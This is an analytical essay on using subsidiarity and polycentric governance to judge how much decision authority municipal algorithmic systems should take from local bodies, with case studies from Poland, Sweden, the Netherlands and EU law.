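# Subsidiarity as a test of how much authority AI systems should take from local bodies

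## What subsidiarity and polycentric governance mean

Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher authority should act only where a lower one cannot do the job well enough. Its classic statement comes from Catholic social teaching. The member states of the European Union wrote it into their treaties, and lawyers and political theorists use it to argue about which level of government should hold a power. Polycentric governance, a newer idea from American political science, is an arrangement in which many decision centres, partly independent and partly overlapping, govern the same field. People developed both ideas for disputes among towns, provinces and states. Local officials now face a similar dispute over how much authority AI systems should have.

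Suppose a town's welfare office rules on applications for emergency help with rent. Its caseworkers read the forms and telephone landlords. A company now offers the office a system, recommended by the national ministry, that can read an application, compare it with tax and benefit records and produce a ruling in seconds. The office could use the system only to fetch the records, or it could let the system send refusals in the town's name before any caseworker has opened the file. Someone has to decide how far the system may go, perhaps the head of the office, the council, or a judge after the first complaint. If the caseworkers stop ruling, the authority the town gives up passes to the people at the ministry or the company who set the system's rules and thresholds. In that sense, those people are at a higher level than the town, even though no law ranks a software company above a council.

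### From Pius XI to the European treaties

The classic statement of subsidiarity is paragraph 79 of *Quadragesimo Anno*, Pope Pius XI's 1931 letter on the social order. Pius thought that individualism had wrecked the associations that once stood between citizens and the state, and that the state was overwhelmed by the burdens it had taken over from them. He called it "an injustice and at the same time a grave evil" to hand a larger association what smaller ones can do. But he conceded in the same paragraph that conditions change, and that many things small associations once did now need large ones.

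That concession matters to the welfare office, because a capable system may be such a change in conditions. But the wrong that Pius described is taking away what the lower body *can* do, even if the higher body would do it better. Some later definitions differ. In the survey article *Subsidiarity* (1998), Andreas Follesdal leaves tasks with the lower units unless a central one would be comparatively more efficient or effective. On Pius's version, a town that handles its rent applications decently keeps them even if software would handle them faster. The town could lose them on Follesdal's wording, because it has to keep up with software that improves every year. Many disputes about AI in local government probably depend on which of the two versions the parties have in mind, often without their noticing.

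Both questions appear in European law. The European Parliament put the idea into a draft treaty in 1984, and the Single European Act of 1986 applied it to environmental policy without naming it. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made it a general rule, which is now in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union. According to the European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity*, the Union may act outside its exclusive powers only where the member states cannot sufficiently achieve an aim (the necessity test) and the Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action (the added value test). The governments that agreed on the word wanted different things from it. According to Katarzyna Granat, in *Subsidiarity as a Principle of EU Governance*, Britain saw it as a way to slow political integration, while the German federal states feared losing powers both to their own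 federal government and to the Union.

This rule does not fully fit the town or the software company. Article 5(3) restrains the Union, so it does not cover a national ministry that takes a task from a town. Granat also points out that the EU version concerns only public bodies, whereas the Catholic one covers society as a whole. The nearest legal text for a town is Article 4(3) of the European Charter of Local Self-Government, which says that the authorities closest to the citizen should generally carry out public responsibilities, and that anyone who gives a task to another authority should weigh the task's extent and nature and the demands of efficiency and economy. A Hungarian analysis, *Subsidiarity as an answer to the crisis of local self-government system* (2025), considers this perhaps the clearest statement of the principle in any legal text. An official can apply it to a software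 supplier only by analogy.

### Two reasons to keep a decision local

People who accept subsidiarity often do so for different reasons. *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle in the EU and Canada* (Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, 2015) traces it to five traditions, and Follesdal's later book *Subsidiarity* lists six justifications. For a decision about software, most of these reduce to two, which can support opposite choices.

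One reason to keep authority local is performance, since authority should sit where it works best. Economic federalists hold that the population that benefits from a public service should control it if that population can fit the service to its needs more efficiently than a distant centre can. They give the local unit no veto, and the centre may overrule a unit that free-rides on its neighbours. The Hungarian analysis gives an example from the pandemic, when officials soon realised that the centre could not sensibly set every curfew because conditions differed from place to place. The welfare office could similarly argue that its caseworkers know which landlords will wait a week for the money, and that the system lacks this information. If the company found a way to get those facts into the system, the office would need another argument.

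The other reason is a claim to self-government. Johannes Althusius, the Calvinist thinker whom some call the father of federalism, saw the state as a covenant among communities that keep their own sphere of authority. The American confederalists feared tyranny and wanted local units to hold a veto. Modern liberal contractualists start from individuals, who have an interest in sharing control over the institutions that shape their options and expectations. Better performance by another body does not satisfy this claim, just as a well-run city has no right to annex a badly run neighbor. How much the claim should weigh against a system that makes fewer mistakes is a separate moral question.

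A town can govern itself and still fail to protect the people it governs. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli cite James Madison's argument that a majority can oppress a minority more easily in a small place than in a large one. They also note that South Africans long used the tradition of subsidiarity that descends from Althusius to justify apartheid's "homelands". They conclude that authority must be allocated to serve individual persons, and that the interests of the local unit do not settle the matter. On that reading, subsidiarity does not justify a caseworker in turning away applicants she dislikes, and software that stops her may serve the principle better than her independence does.

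### The duty to help

The word "subsidiarity" comes from the Latin *subsidium*, a reserve or, by extension, help. Pius wrote that every social activity should "furnish help" to the members of society and "never destroy and absorb them". According to an article at E-International Relations, later theorists called the prohibition negative subsidiarity, which forbids unnecessary action at the higher level, and the duty positive subsidiarity, which requires the higher level to act when the lower units cannot achieve certain ends on their own. Follesdal finds the same pairing long before Pius in the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who made the family responsible first, then the community, then the ruler. Mencius added that a ruler must not tax people so heavily that they can no longer do their own duties.

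If the welfare office takes six weeks to answer an urgent application, it is failing, and the ministry cannot simply leave the town to deal with it. But under the duty to help, the ministry should first ask what would help the office recover, such as two more caseworkers, access to the tax records, or the AI system in a role that leaves rulings to the staff. If that help does not work, a higher authority may take the place of the failing one, as the Hungarian analysis allows. A ministry that goes straight from the backlog to automated rulings skips the first step. Unlike the ministry, the company owes the town only what the contract provides, so if anyone wants it to strengthen the office as well as sell to it, the contract has to require that.

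### Many centres instead of one staircase

Subsidiarity, at least in its legal form, treats government as a hierarchy and concerns which level should handle a task. Polycentric governance starts instead from many bodies working side by side. Around 1960, many reformers thought American metropolitan regions suffered because federal and state agencies, counties, cities and special districts all worked there without anyone governing the region as a whole. Their ideal was a single dominant centre, which Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) opposed and called "Gargantua". In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, they described such a region as a polycentric political system, with many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of one another.

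Vincent Ostrom returned to the definition in *Polycentricity* (1972). In a polycentric system, he wrote, many officials and decision structures hold limited and fairly autonomous powers to make, enforce and change legal relationships, and none has an ultimate monopoly of legitimate force. In a monocentric system, one office has that monopoly. He argued that overlap need not be wasteful. The FBI, for example, does not necessarily duplicate the work of state and local police. He thought a polycentric system is efficient only if its units match the scale of the effects they deal with, cooperate where joint work is beneficial, and have some way to settle their conflicts. He also conceded that the 1961 article had neglected the general system of rules within which the centres adjust to one another, an element he took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

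A polycentric order is more than a decentralised hierarchy. In a hierarchy, the centre can take back the powers it delegates, and a superior may direct a subordinate or even abolish it. The bodies in a polycentric order hold powers that did not come from the centre, and several of them may work on the same matter at once. In the case of the welfare office, an official would ask who else can review a refused rent application, and whether they would use the same software, rather than whether the town or the ministry should rule on applications. An appeal panel or an ombudsman counts as a separate centre only if it can come to its own view.

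Ostrom warned that a polycentric structure on paper does not guarantee polycentric conduct, and software makes that warning more pressing. Fifty towns may each freely choose the same system, and a family refused in one would then be refused in all of them. The 1961 article gives an older example of a supplier extending its reach through what it supplied. Los Angeles built the first great aqueduct into its region, and neighbouring areas that wanted the water had to let the city annex or absorb them. Many resisted, and later supplies came through a water district that the communities set up together. Software companies do not ask towns to dissolve themselves, but a town that can no longer process a claim without a company's system has lost some of its power to refuse the next version.

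### The authority ladder

Welfare offices can "use AI" in ways that have little in common. It helps to sort these uses into five levels by how much authority the system holds.

| Step | What the system does | An everyday municipal example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Supplies facts and leaves the conclusion to officials | A map shows the roads engineer where residents have reported potholes, and she picks the streets to repair |
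| Recommend | Proposes an outcome that takes effect only if an official adopts it | Software proposes a household for an empty council flat, and a housing officer signs the offer or chooses another |
| Decide unless overridden | Produces an outcome that takes effect unless an official steps in | A clerk sees the day's parking-permit decisions in a queue, and whatever he leaves alone goes out at five o'clock |
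| Decide subject to appeal | Rules by itself, after which the person affected can ask for a review | A system allots school places, and parents who object go to an appeal panel |
| Decide finally | Rules by itself, and nobody reviews the result | A controller sets the length of the green light at a junction |

The housing officer and the parking clerk may use similar screens, but no household gets the flat unless she acts, while the permits go out unless he stops them. With school places, the job of catching mistakes passes from a paid official to the parents, some of whom will not know that they can appeal.

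A system can be on a high step even when the stakes are low. The traffic controller has the most authority in the table and does little harm with it, while a recommendation to take a child into care could change several lives. The steps describe formal authority, which is the legal right to decide. In practice, a system's real authority, or effective control over what is decided, may be a step or two higher, for instance when the clerk has ten minutes to clear four hundred permits.

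### What the two ideas would have to settle

Da Silva and Weinstock, in *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept*, define final authority as the power to decide without another body substituting its own decision. They argue that it should presumptively belong to the claimant closest to the decision or to the people it affects, and they note that most definitions also require this claimant to be capable of dealing with the problem. On the ladder, the welfare office keeps final authority at "inform" and "recommend". At "decide unless overridden", it keeps that authority if its staff have the time and knowledge to step in. At "decide subject to appeal", final authority passes to whoever hears the appeals, so it matters whether the panel belongs to the town or to the ministry. At "decide finally", the office no longer has final authority.

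The presumption therefore favours a low step, and Follesdal's account puts the burden of argument on whoever wants to centralise. A company does not meet that burden by pointing to a modern interface, and a council can decline the company's offer without first proving that its own caseworkers never make mistakes.

It is much less clear what would discharge this burden. Follesdal concedes that subsidiarity helps only when the ultimate objectives are already set. If the aim is to pay eligible tenants within two days, the software is probably the better choice. If the aim is to keep families from eviction, including families whose papers are a mess, the caseworkers might be. Whoever sets the aim partly makes the decision, and the principle does not settle who that should be. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli quote the legal scholar Gareth Davies, who complained that European subsidiarity takes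 the Community's goals for granted and addresses only who should carry them out. They describe a similar drift in Canada, where the Supreme Court's test of whether the provinces are unable to deal with a matter has tended to justify more federal power. Da Silva, in *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers*, goes further and finds that the principle by itself allocates very little, because the guidance comes from the underlying interests. Granat also notes that the EU treaty contains no rule on when a power should go back to the member states, and a town whose office has recovered would want such a rule.

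The question is whether subsidiarity and polycentric governance can identify a step on the ladder for a particular decision, or whether they only restate the disagreement between the town and the ministry in more formal terms. A fair standard is that two officials who disagree about the rent software should be able to apply the criteria to the same office and either arrive at the same step or find the specific fact on which they differ.

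## Working out whose authority an AI system takes

Two officials who disagree about the rent software may be arguing about different things, one about who signs the refusal and the other about who chose the income limit behind it. A ruling on a rent application depends on a series of choices that different people make at different times, and a system can take over some of them and not others. The first step is therefore to split the decision into these choices and record who makes each one before and after the system is introduced.

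### Five parts of one decision

Five parts are enough for most decisions about individual people. The last two columns of the table show them for the rent office, assuming the town buys the company's system, keeps its default settings and lets it send out rulings.

| Part | What it settles | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Whom the help is for | The council | The council |
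| Choosing the data | Which facts count, and in what form | The caseworker, who asks what she thinks she needs to know | The company, which chose the records that the system reads |
| Setting the threshold | The point at which the answer changes from yes to no | The caseworker, by judgement | The company, through its default settings |
| Deciding the case | What this applicant gets | The caseworker | The system |
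| Hearing the appeal | Whether the ruling stands | The council's panel | The council's panel |

The council still makes the rule and hears the complaints. But the rule limits help to households in urgent need without specifying how many weeks of arrears make a case urgent. The caseworker used to judge that household by household. Now the company's software applies the same number of weeks to everyone in town.

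Each entry should name a person or an office rather than "the algorithm", because somebody chose the algorithm's settings. For each row, it helps to ask who could change that part next week without anyone else's permission. If the town has to send the company a request and wait for the next version, the company holds that part. If nobody at the town can find out what the threshold is, the town does not hold it either. In a system that learns from past cases, nobody types in a threshold, so the entry goes to whoever picked the cases and the outcome the system learned to predict.

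### The right to decide and the power to decide

The table should record both formal and real authority, a distinction the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose among projects, some of them ruinous, and either can put effort into finding out which are good. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate does, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice could be far worse. She keeps formal authority because she can still refuse, but he has real authority because he has in effect made the decision.

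The same model explains why a boss has less reason to check a good adviser. Let B be what the boss gains from her favourite project, e the probability that the subordinate knows which projects are good, and α the probability that his favourite also gives her B. If she stays ignorant, she can expect αeB from accepting his proposals, so knowing for herself is worth (1 − αe)B. This falls from B when e = 0 to 0.28B when e = 0.9 and α = 0.8.

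Here the caseworker is the boss and the system is the subordinate. As the system improves, she has less reason to open the file, so she loses the knowledge she would need to overrule it. Software has no preferred projects, so α measures how well the settings the company or the ministry chose fit the town's aims. She cannot estimate α without opening some files.

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced this kind of loss through the Dutch system of student grants. Officials at the State Student Grants Department once knew most of their applicants and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. They had so much leeway that they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s,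 first to store records and print decisions. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. They were still formally responsible for each assessment, but in practice they "merely pressed a button". After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

Bovens and Zouridis describe a shift from street-level to screen-level to system-level bureaucracy. "Street-level bureaucrat" is the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for an official who deals directly with citizens and has real discretion over what they get. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles individual cases unless a citizen complains. Discretion passes to the designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn a statute into definitions and decision trees. The designers of the Dutch grants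 system, for example, had to decide what the law's rules on travel expenses meant, and the administrative court rejected their reading.

In terms of the five parts, discretion moves from deciding the case to choosing the data and setting the threshold. One advantage is that the program was not influenced by whether a student came by car, as an official looking out of the window could be. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research showing that decisions are much sounder legally when expert systems fully support them. The disadvantages are rigidity and a different kind of error. A designer's mistake about travel expenses affects every student the rule covers, while a prejudiced official wronged only the people who came to his desk.

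### Upward, or from a person to a machine

Student grants were a national matter from the start, so no town lost authority when computers took them over. Authority passed from officials to system designers within the national administration. With Dutch traffic fines, a machine replaced human judgement, and a central office also gained authority that people on the spot had held. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a judge had the last word. Under the new system, cameras record the offence and a new central collection agency sends out a fixed fine with no human involved. A prosecutor used to be able to reduce a fine if a traffic sign had been missing, but Bovens and Zouridis write that the law no longer allows this.

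Either change can happen without the other. A town whose own staff write a program and control every setting has moved authority from an official to a machine, but the town as a whole has lost none. A ministry that imposes a binding paper checklist takes authority from towns without using a computer. People who confuse the two changes tend to defend the wrong thing. A council may fight for its caseworkers' signatures to protect local self-government but never ask who sets the cut-off, or it may accept a national scoring system because a local person still signs.

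Subsidiarity is about the upward transfer of authority. Whether a machine should replace an official within the same body is a question of fairness, accuracy and law, and it would arise in a ministry too. But replacing officials with software can lead to an upward transfer. Bovens and Zouridis expect that once an agency has introduced such software, pressure will grow to centralise the agency, formalise its legal rules and standardise its work. A town that starts with its own program should therefore fill in the table again when it joins a shared platform or buys an upgrade.

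### Whether a tool can be a level of government

A sceptic will say that this misuses subsidiarity, which ranks bodies that can hold duties, such as families, towns and states. On this view, a program is a tool, like a filing cabinet, so the principle doesn't apply to it.

This is correct about the program itself, and it answers some complaints. If the town controls every setting, no higher level has gained authority, and a caseworker who dislikes the software needs a different argument against it. But the point does not defend a ministry or company that makes decisions through the software. If a ministry sets a cut-off that the town cannot change, the effect is much the same as sending the town an order.

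The Catholic tradition now treats technology companies in this way. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on artificial intelligence, Leo XIV (2026) writes that large economic and technological companies have replaced the state as the highest level in the digital revolution, because they hold "de facto power over the conditions of everyday life" (paragraph 71). This power is close to what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. He wants such companies to accept independent checks, openness about their algorithms, fair access to data and ways for people to seek redress. In paragraph 72, he asks states and transnational institutions to make sure that local communities, schools and associations have a voice in decisions on matters such as access to services and data management.

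An encyclical does not bind local councils, and Leo seems to be thinking mainly of platforms that control what people see and what they can earn. A firm that sells one town a program for scheduling bin collections has no such power. Whether a supplier counts as a higher level depends on which parts of the decision it controls, which the table can show. Paragraph 72 also relies on the state to protect local bodies from the companies, which is awkward when the state is the level gaining authority.

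In *Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?*, Conwill, Levis Scheirer and Scheirer (2026) try to apply the principle to software by ranking control over a program at three levels: the user, the community (which includes an employer or a school) and the platform. They monitored the data that operating systems, browsers, chat programs and other everyday software send out, and asked ordinary users which level of control they thought necessary for each. The worst mismatch was in chat, where users wanted the most privacy but programs such as Slack and Discord shared their data. People were more willing to leave control with the platform for browsers, search engines and social media.

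This is evidence that an outsider can place a program at a level by observing what it does, but it is much weaker evidence about public decisions. Conwill and colleagues studied the collection of personal data, and they took "necessary" to mean what their interviewees thought necessary. The EU's necessity test does not depend on anyone's preferences, and a town could be happy with a system it does not need. The study's middle level fits a council well, though, and the interviewees wanted more control there than they had. Conwill and colleagues also report a proposal from *Red Hat Research Quarterly* that each community should get as much access to the components of an open-source model as its use requires. A town might get the right to change a threshold, for example, but not the ability to retrain the model.

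### Poland's profiles for the unemployed

The Polish government's scoring of unemployed people, which ran from 2014 to 2019, is a good test of the method. An administrative court ruled that the scoring formula was public information, so outsiders could compare it with the law. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) made that comparison in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* and interviewed people who had built the system.

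Poland's labour offices have belonged to local government since 2000. The labour ministry could not give them orders, but it could propose laws and develop their software. The offices had far too few places on active programmes, such as training or subsidised jobs. In 2011, fewer than 13 in every 100 registered unemployed people got one. About 90 per cent of the unemployed belonged to groups with legal priority, so the law hardly narrowed the choice, and local staff decided who got a place.

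From 2014, every office had to use a national questionnaire with 24 items. The software filled in eight from existing records, and the caseworker filled in the other sixteen during an interview by choosing from fixed answers. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points. The software added up the points under two headings, distance from the labour market and readiness to enter it. It then multiplied the sums by coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries to propose one of three profiles. People in profile I could get job placement and, if the office saw a reason, a few other services. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help. People in profile III could get almost nothing except special programmes, which many offices did not run.

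*E-government in the welfare state* (2016), by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog that campaigned against the system, also lists 24 items scored from 0 to 8, and it reports that 38 per cent of local offices offered no programme for profile III. The foundation's main study drew on statistics from 100 labour offices and on interviews with officials and unemployed people (Fundacja Panoptykon, 2016).

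| Part | Before 2014 | On paper, 2014–2019 | In practice, 2014–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Parliament, in terms so broad that local offices chose | Parliament, which asked for help "appropriate" to each person's needs | The ministry, which fixed in advance how many people each profile should hold |
| Choosing the data | Presumably the local office, for the most part | The minister, in a regulation listing 15 factors | The ministry's team, through the questions and fixed answers |
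| Setting the threshold | The local office | The local office, weighing the factors case by case | The ministry, through points, coefficients and boundaries |
| Deciding the case | The caseworker | The caseworker | Mostly the formula |
| Hearing the appeal | No profile existed to contest | A new profile only if the person's life had changed | Much the same |

The local office seems to have kept all the authority on the "deciding the case" row. An explanatory memorandum in the papers of the Sejm, Poland's lower house, still described the local adviser as the person who took the final decision, which would put the system at "recommend" on the authority ladder. Yet caseworkers corrected fewer than 4 per cent of the profiles, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur. Caseworkers had to give reasons only if they departed from the proposal.

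The staff may still have been using their own judgment despite the low override rate. Some may have agreed with the profiles. Others entered answers that would produce the profile they wanted, so they had more influence than the rate reflects. In *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas describes clerks who adjusted a profile to suit the unemployed person, clerks who used it as one part of a wider assessment, and many who treated the computer's result as final. The Panoptykon Foundation found that the criteria were unclear even to the clerks, so those who tried to steer the result were largely guessing.

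The ministry mainly took authority from parliament. Its team tuned the formula to put 20 per cent of people in profile I, 60 per cent in profile II and 20 per cent in profile III. In 2015, after parliament had finished with the matter, the ministry changed the target to 15, 70 and 15. It estimated that the change would affect more than a tenth of the unemployed, hundreds of thousands of people. Parliament did not know about either target, and neither has any connection with what a particular person needs. The formula does not seem to have met either target. Niklas gives the actual shares as 2, 65 and 33 per cent, so far more people got the least help than the ministry had planned.

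The wording of the questions also reflected policy choices. One item asked what people would do to improve their chances of finding work, and the ministry's handbook treated a willingness to work without a contract as a good sign, although Polish labour law requires a written one. Another asked for the main reason for registering and allowed only one answer, although the regulation referred to reasons in the plural. The Panoptykon Foundation pointed out that the listed causes of unemployment left out homelessness and time in prison.

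Bovens and Zouridis expected designers to gain the discretion, but in Poland the ministry made the main choices itself, with help from staff of eight local offices. A statistician joined later, with the narrow task of tuning the formula to the shares the ministry wanted. The questionnaire was designed before the law was finished. Its final paper version existed by mid-December 2013, and the ministry published the draft regulation that the questionnaire was supposed to implement on 30 December. Bovens and Zouridis also thought that many independent agencies would feel less pressure to automate. In Poland, the offices' independence was part of the ministry's motive for automating, because a shared formula let it regain control that it had no legal power to take back.

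The ministry's position has some merit. Without common criteria, a jobless person in one county may get training that someone in the same circumstances in the next county does not, and the ministry reported that the algorithm had greatly reduced such differences. The local staff who helped build it also had their own reasons to want it, since it cut the number of people competing for scarce places. But eight offices could not consent for the rest, and a ministry can openly make the case for uniform criteria to parliament.

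On 6 June 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018). According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, the Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, specified the personal data that offices had to process. The Ombudsman had also complained that the law gave people no adequate way to challenge a profile, and the Tribunal later alerted parliament and the minister to gaps in the procedure for setting profiles. The government abolished profiling in 2019, a decision Flaszyńska (2020) attributes mainly to the ruling and also to an evaluation in the labour offices.

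The Tribunal's objection was about which national institution may fill the second row of the table. If parliament had copied the list of data into the statute, the objection would no longer have applied. But the ministry would still have held the thresholds, and the local offices would have been no better off.

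## Checking what the law lets a system decide

Poland's profiles had been in use for four years when the Constitutional Tribunal found fault with their legal basis. A town can avoid this by checking how much authority the law lets a system have before it compares error rates or prices. Norrtälje, a Swedish municipality, seems to have taken these steps in the wrong order. According to AlgorithmWatch's *A Swedish town bought an AI to spot children at risk*, its social services started a project in 2019 to speed up the handling of reports about children at risk. The project cost 2.7 million crowns (about €270,000) and included an AI component, which the town then decided not to use, partly because it doubted that using it would be lawful.

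The legal check establishes only the most authority the town may give an AI system. The town may always give it less, and whether it should give as much as the law allows is a separate question.

Most of the laws below draw one line across the ladder, just above "recommend". The step "decide unless overridden" causes trouble because a person still seems to be in charge. The Swedish government's bill on municipal decisions, *Prop. 2021/22:125* (Regeringen, 2022), defines an automated decision as one that a machine makes without any official taking an active part in the individual case. The parking clerk who lets unopened permits go out at five o'clock takes no active part in them, so under this definition the machine decides. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) does not count a decision as automated if its system drafts the decision and an officer then handles the matter.

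### Article 22 and scores that count as decisions

Inside the EU, national rules must comply with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them, or affects them in a similarly significant way. A 2022 guide for members of SKR, the Swedish association of municipalities and regions, *Automatiserat beslutsfattande och ny lag om proportionella val i kommuner och regioner*, gives the refusal of housing benefit as an example of a legal effect. A refusal from the rent office must be one too. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads the article as a prohibition in principle, as the law firm Bristows points out in *Who is making the (automated) decisions*, so it applies even if nobody invokes the right.

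There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. A welfare office needs a statute, because it can hardly rely on the consent of someone who is about to lose a flat and is not free to say no. If the system uses sensitive data, such as an illness that explains the arrears, Article 22 also requires safeguards and either explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

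The SCHUFA case, C-634/21, concerned the meaning of the word "decision". A bank refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told OQ the score and the outline of its method but kept the weights secret, and the data protection authority of the state of Hesse took no action against it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. If that were right, OQ would have had no useful remedy, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA, which did know, had not made the decision.

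The CJEU closed this gap in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site on constitutional law, stresses that this ruling depended on the referring German court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

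The judgment concerned a bank, and courts still have to work out how far it applies to public offices. But Article 22 covers both authorities and companies, and the judgment's reasoning fits the rent office well. If caseworkers there sign nearly every refusal the software proposes, a system on the "recommend" step may legally be deciding, and the company may need its own legal basis. Refusals should be checked separately, because an office could question half of the proposed payments and none of the proposed refusals, and its overall override rate would still look healthy.

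In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which such decisions are lawful. Anyone who relies on the article should check whether that proposal has become law.

### Trelleborg and the Swedish reform

Trelleborg, a town of about 40,000 in the far south of Sweden, began automating decisions on social assistance in 2017. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation* describes the system. First-time applicants met a caseworker, then had to reapply every month. When they reapplied online, software that the town named Ernst and presented as a digital co-worker compared their income and expenses with the previous month's and checked records from seven agencies, such as tax returns and student loans. It approved or rejected the application in under a minute, where a decision could previously take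 two days. If the applicant's situation had changed a lot, the software passed the file to a caseworker instead. It handled about one reapplication in three.

The legality of Trelleborg's system was doubtful. In Swedish municipalities elected committees hold the power to decide, and the Local Government Act let them delegate it to employees, among others, but did not mention machines. Trelleborg and its lawyers thought the Act allowed the system, while according to AlgorithmWatch all other authorities thought it did not. In 2018 a new Administrative Procedure Act expressly allowed national agencies to automate decisions. A national agency could therefore automate parental benefit, while a town could not automate its own social assistance without legal risk, so the law favoured automation at the higher level.

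Trelleborg replied that it always made an individual assessment, because a caseworker saw every new applicant and every changed situation. This answers a complaint about careless decisions, but not the legal objection that nobody with the power to decide had decided the application for a given month.

The town of Kungsbacka adopted the "Trelleborg model" in 2018, and 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest, partly because they thought the automated part might be illegal. A trade union economist, Simon Vinge, asked Trelleborg how the system reached its decisions. More than a year later, after he had complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, he received some screenshots and a flow chart. The journalist Freddi Ramel went to court for the source code and won, because the judges held that it was an official document. The code had 136,000 lines in 127 files, and nobody could interpret it reliably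 without the data. It also contained the names and social security numbers of about 250 people.

The government ordered an inquiry in January 2020, and parliament changed the law in 2022. The amendment, *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (2022), took effect on 1 July. It added "an automated decision function" to the list of those to whom a committee may delegate a matter or group of matters. Sundsvall, a northern municipality, had begun preparing in January. Its goal, according to Sundsvalls kommun's *Snabbare och bättre service med automatiserade beslut* (2022), was to issue its first automated decision on the day the law changed.

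The government mainly argued that there was no reason to treat towns and national agencies differently. It expected automation to bring quicker answers and give staff more time for cases that need investigation. In the consultation, a research centre at Linköping University argued that the full council should approve handing power to software, because this is fundamentally different from handing it to an employee. Some municipalities preferred to leave the choice to the committees, and the government agreed. Vinge's union wanted rules on when AI is unsuitable. The government rejected such a "black list" and left the exact boundary to those who apply the law.

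Under Sweden's Local Government Act, full councils cannot automate their own decisions. Committees cannot delegate, to a person or a machine, decisions about aims, scope or quality. Nor can they delegate exercises of public power over individuals that raise questions of principle or are otherwise of major importance. Four further bans apply only to machines. In the wording in force since 1 January 2024, from *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (2023), they cover decisions that courts can review only for legality, decisions that nobody can appeal, procurement, and schemes in which residents choose among approved providers.

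These bans follow from Article 22. The government thought that the Administrative Procedure Act supplied the safeguards the GDPR requires, so it excluded decisions to which that Act does not fully apply. One odd result, which SKR mentions in passing, is that a machine may not decide on a resident's parking permit, because nobody can appeal the decision. Social assistance is not on the list of bans, although a wrong refusal of it does far more damage.

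Other statutes restrict automation further. For example, only a chief psychiatrist may take certain decisions on compulsory care, and SKR read the duty to let children give their views as an obstacle to automation. SKR was citing a Social Services Act that was replaced in July 2025, so a committee has to check the current provisions. The committee also stays responsible for what the system does. It must keep staff who can handle cases by hand, and it may take back a single case or withdraw the whole delegation. SKR states that municipalities had no legal basis for automated decisions before the reform, which, if correct, means that Trelleborg issued automated refusals and payments without a legal basis for the first five years.

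### Four other ways to draw the line

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a *Beurteilungsspielraum*, room to judge whether a vague term applies (lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). Towns usually work under their own state's act, and North Rhine-Westphalia's uses the same words (lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz NRW*). Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, describe the benefit of automation as letting officials concentrate on atypical cases and on tasks that need judgement and empathy.

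When the Bundestag passed this rule, it also amended the code on social benefits, according to FÖV Speyer's *Legal requirements and legal limits of fully automated administrative procedures*. Section 31a of that code does not mention discretion. It allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it requires the authority to consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automated procedure would miss. A German official who asks whether decisions on rent help can be fully automated must therefore first find out which code governs them.

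Finland's rules, in force since 1 May 2023, are closer to the German social code than to section 35a. They allow an automated decision if the matter does not need individual consideration, as the pension insurer Varma explains in *Automated decision-making*. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, sends a matter to an official if anything in it needs a case-by-case assessment, and does not use learning AI for automated decisions. The government's proposal covered only rule-based automation, according to a presentation by the legal researcher Hanne Hirvonen (2023). According to the Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making*, people can apply for a review of a negative automated decision, and the authority must decide separately to introduce each automated procedure.

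France takes a different approach. In 2018 a group of senators challenged a data protection law that let authorities decide individual cases by algorithm alone. They argued that self-learning programs would end up making the rules, a power that belongs to the government. In its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*, the Constitutional Council upheld the law because it only allowed authorities to apply criteria that they had set in advance. The Council also ruled that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. Paula Forteza's *Amendement n° CL237* (2018) had already required authorities to control the program well enough to explain to each person, in detail and in intelligible form, how it worked in their case. If the town's software comes with weights that the company will not disclose, it fails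 in France even if the rule leaves no discretion.

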